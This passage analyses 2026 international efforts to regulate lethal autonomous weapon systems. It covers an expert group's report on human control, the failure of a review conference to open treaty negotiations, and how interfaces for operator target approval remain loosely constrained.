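The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the report covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The report therefore does not seem to cover a drone that cannot attack until an operator approves the target.

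A drone with an additional automatic mode seems to be covered, even if its crew never uses that mode. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair stressed that a system's capabilities matter rather than its purpose. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen and a category within which the software picks the objects. Batch approval is hard to classify under this distinction because the software finds the candidates and a person then approves them together.

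Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) found in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop these weapons, and they called for stronger technical standards.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not start the negotiations on binding rules that supporters of a treaty had hoped for. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared in the final hours. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding. Because the process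 needs consensus, any state can block it.

The directive, the declaration and the UN drafts let armies and manufacturers decide how many candidate targets to show, whether to preselect one, whether to display a confidence score and how much work approval should take. The common requirement that an interface be understandable does little to narrow these choices. An operator can easily understand a single red box with an "approve" button and still approve the wrong target. The calls to reduce automation bias address the problem more directly, but a manufacturer could meet them with a display that makes operators reject right and wrong proposals alike.
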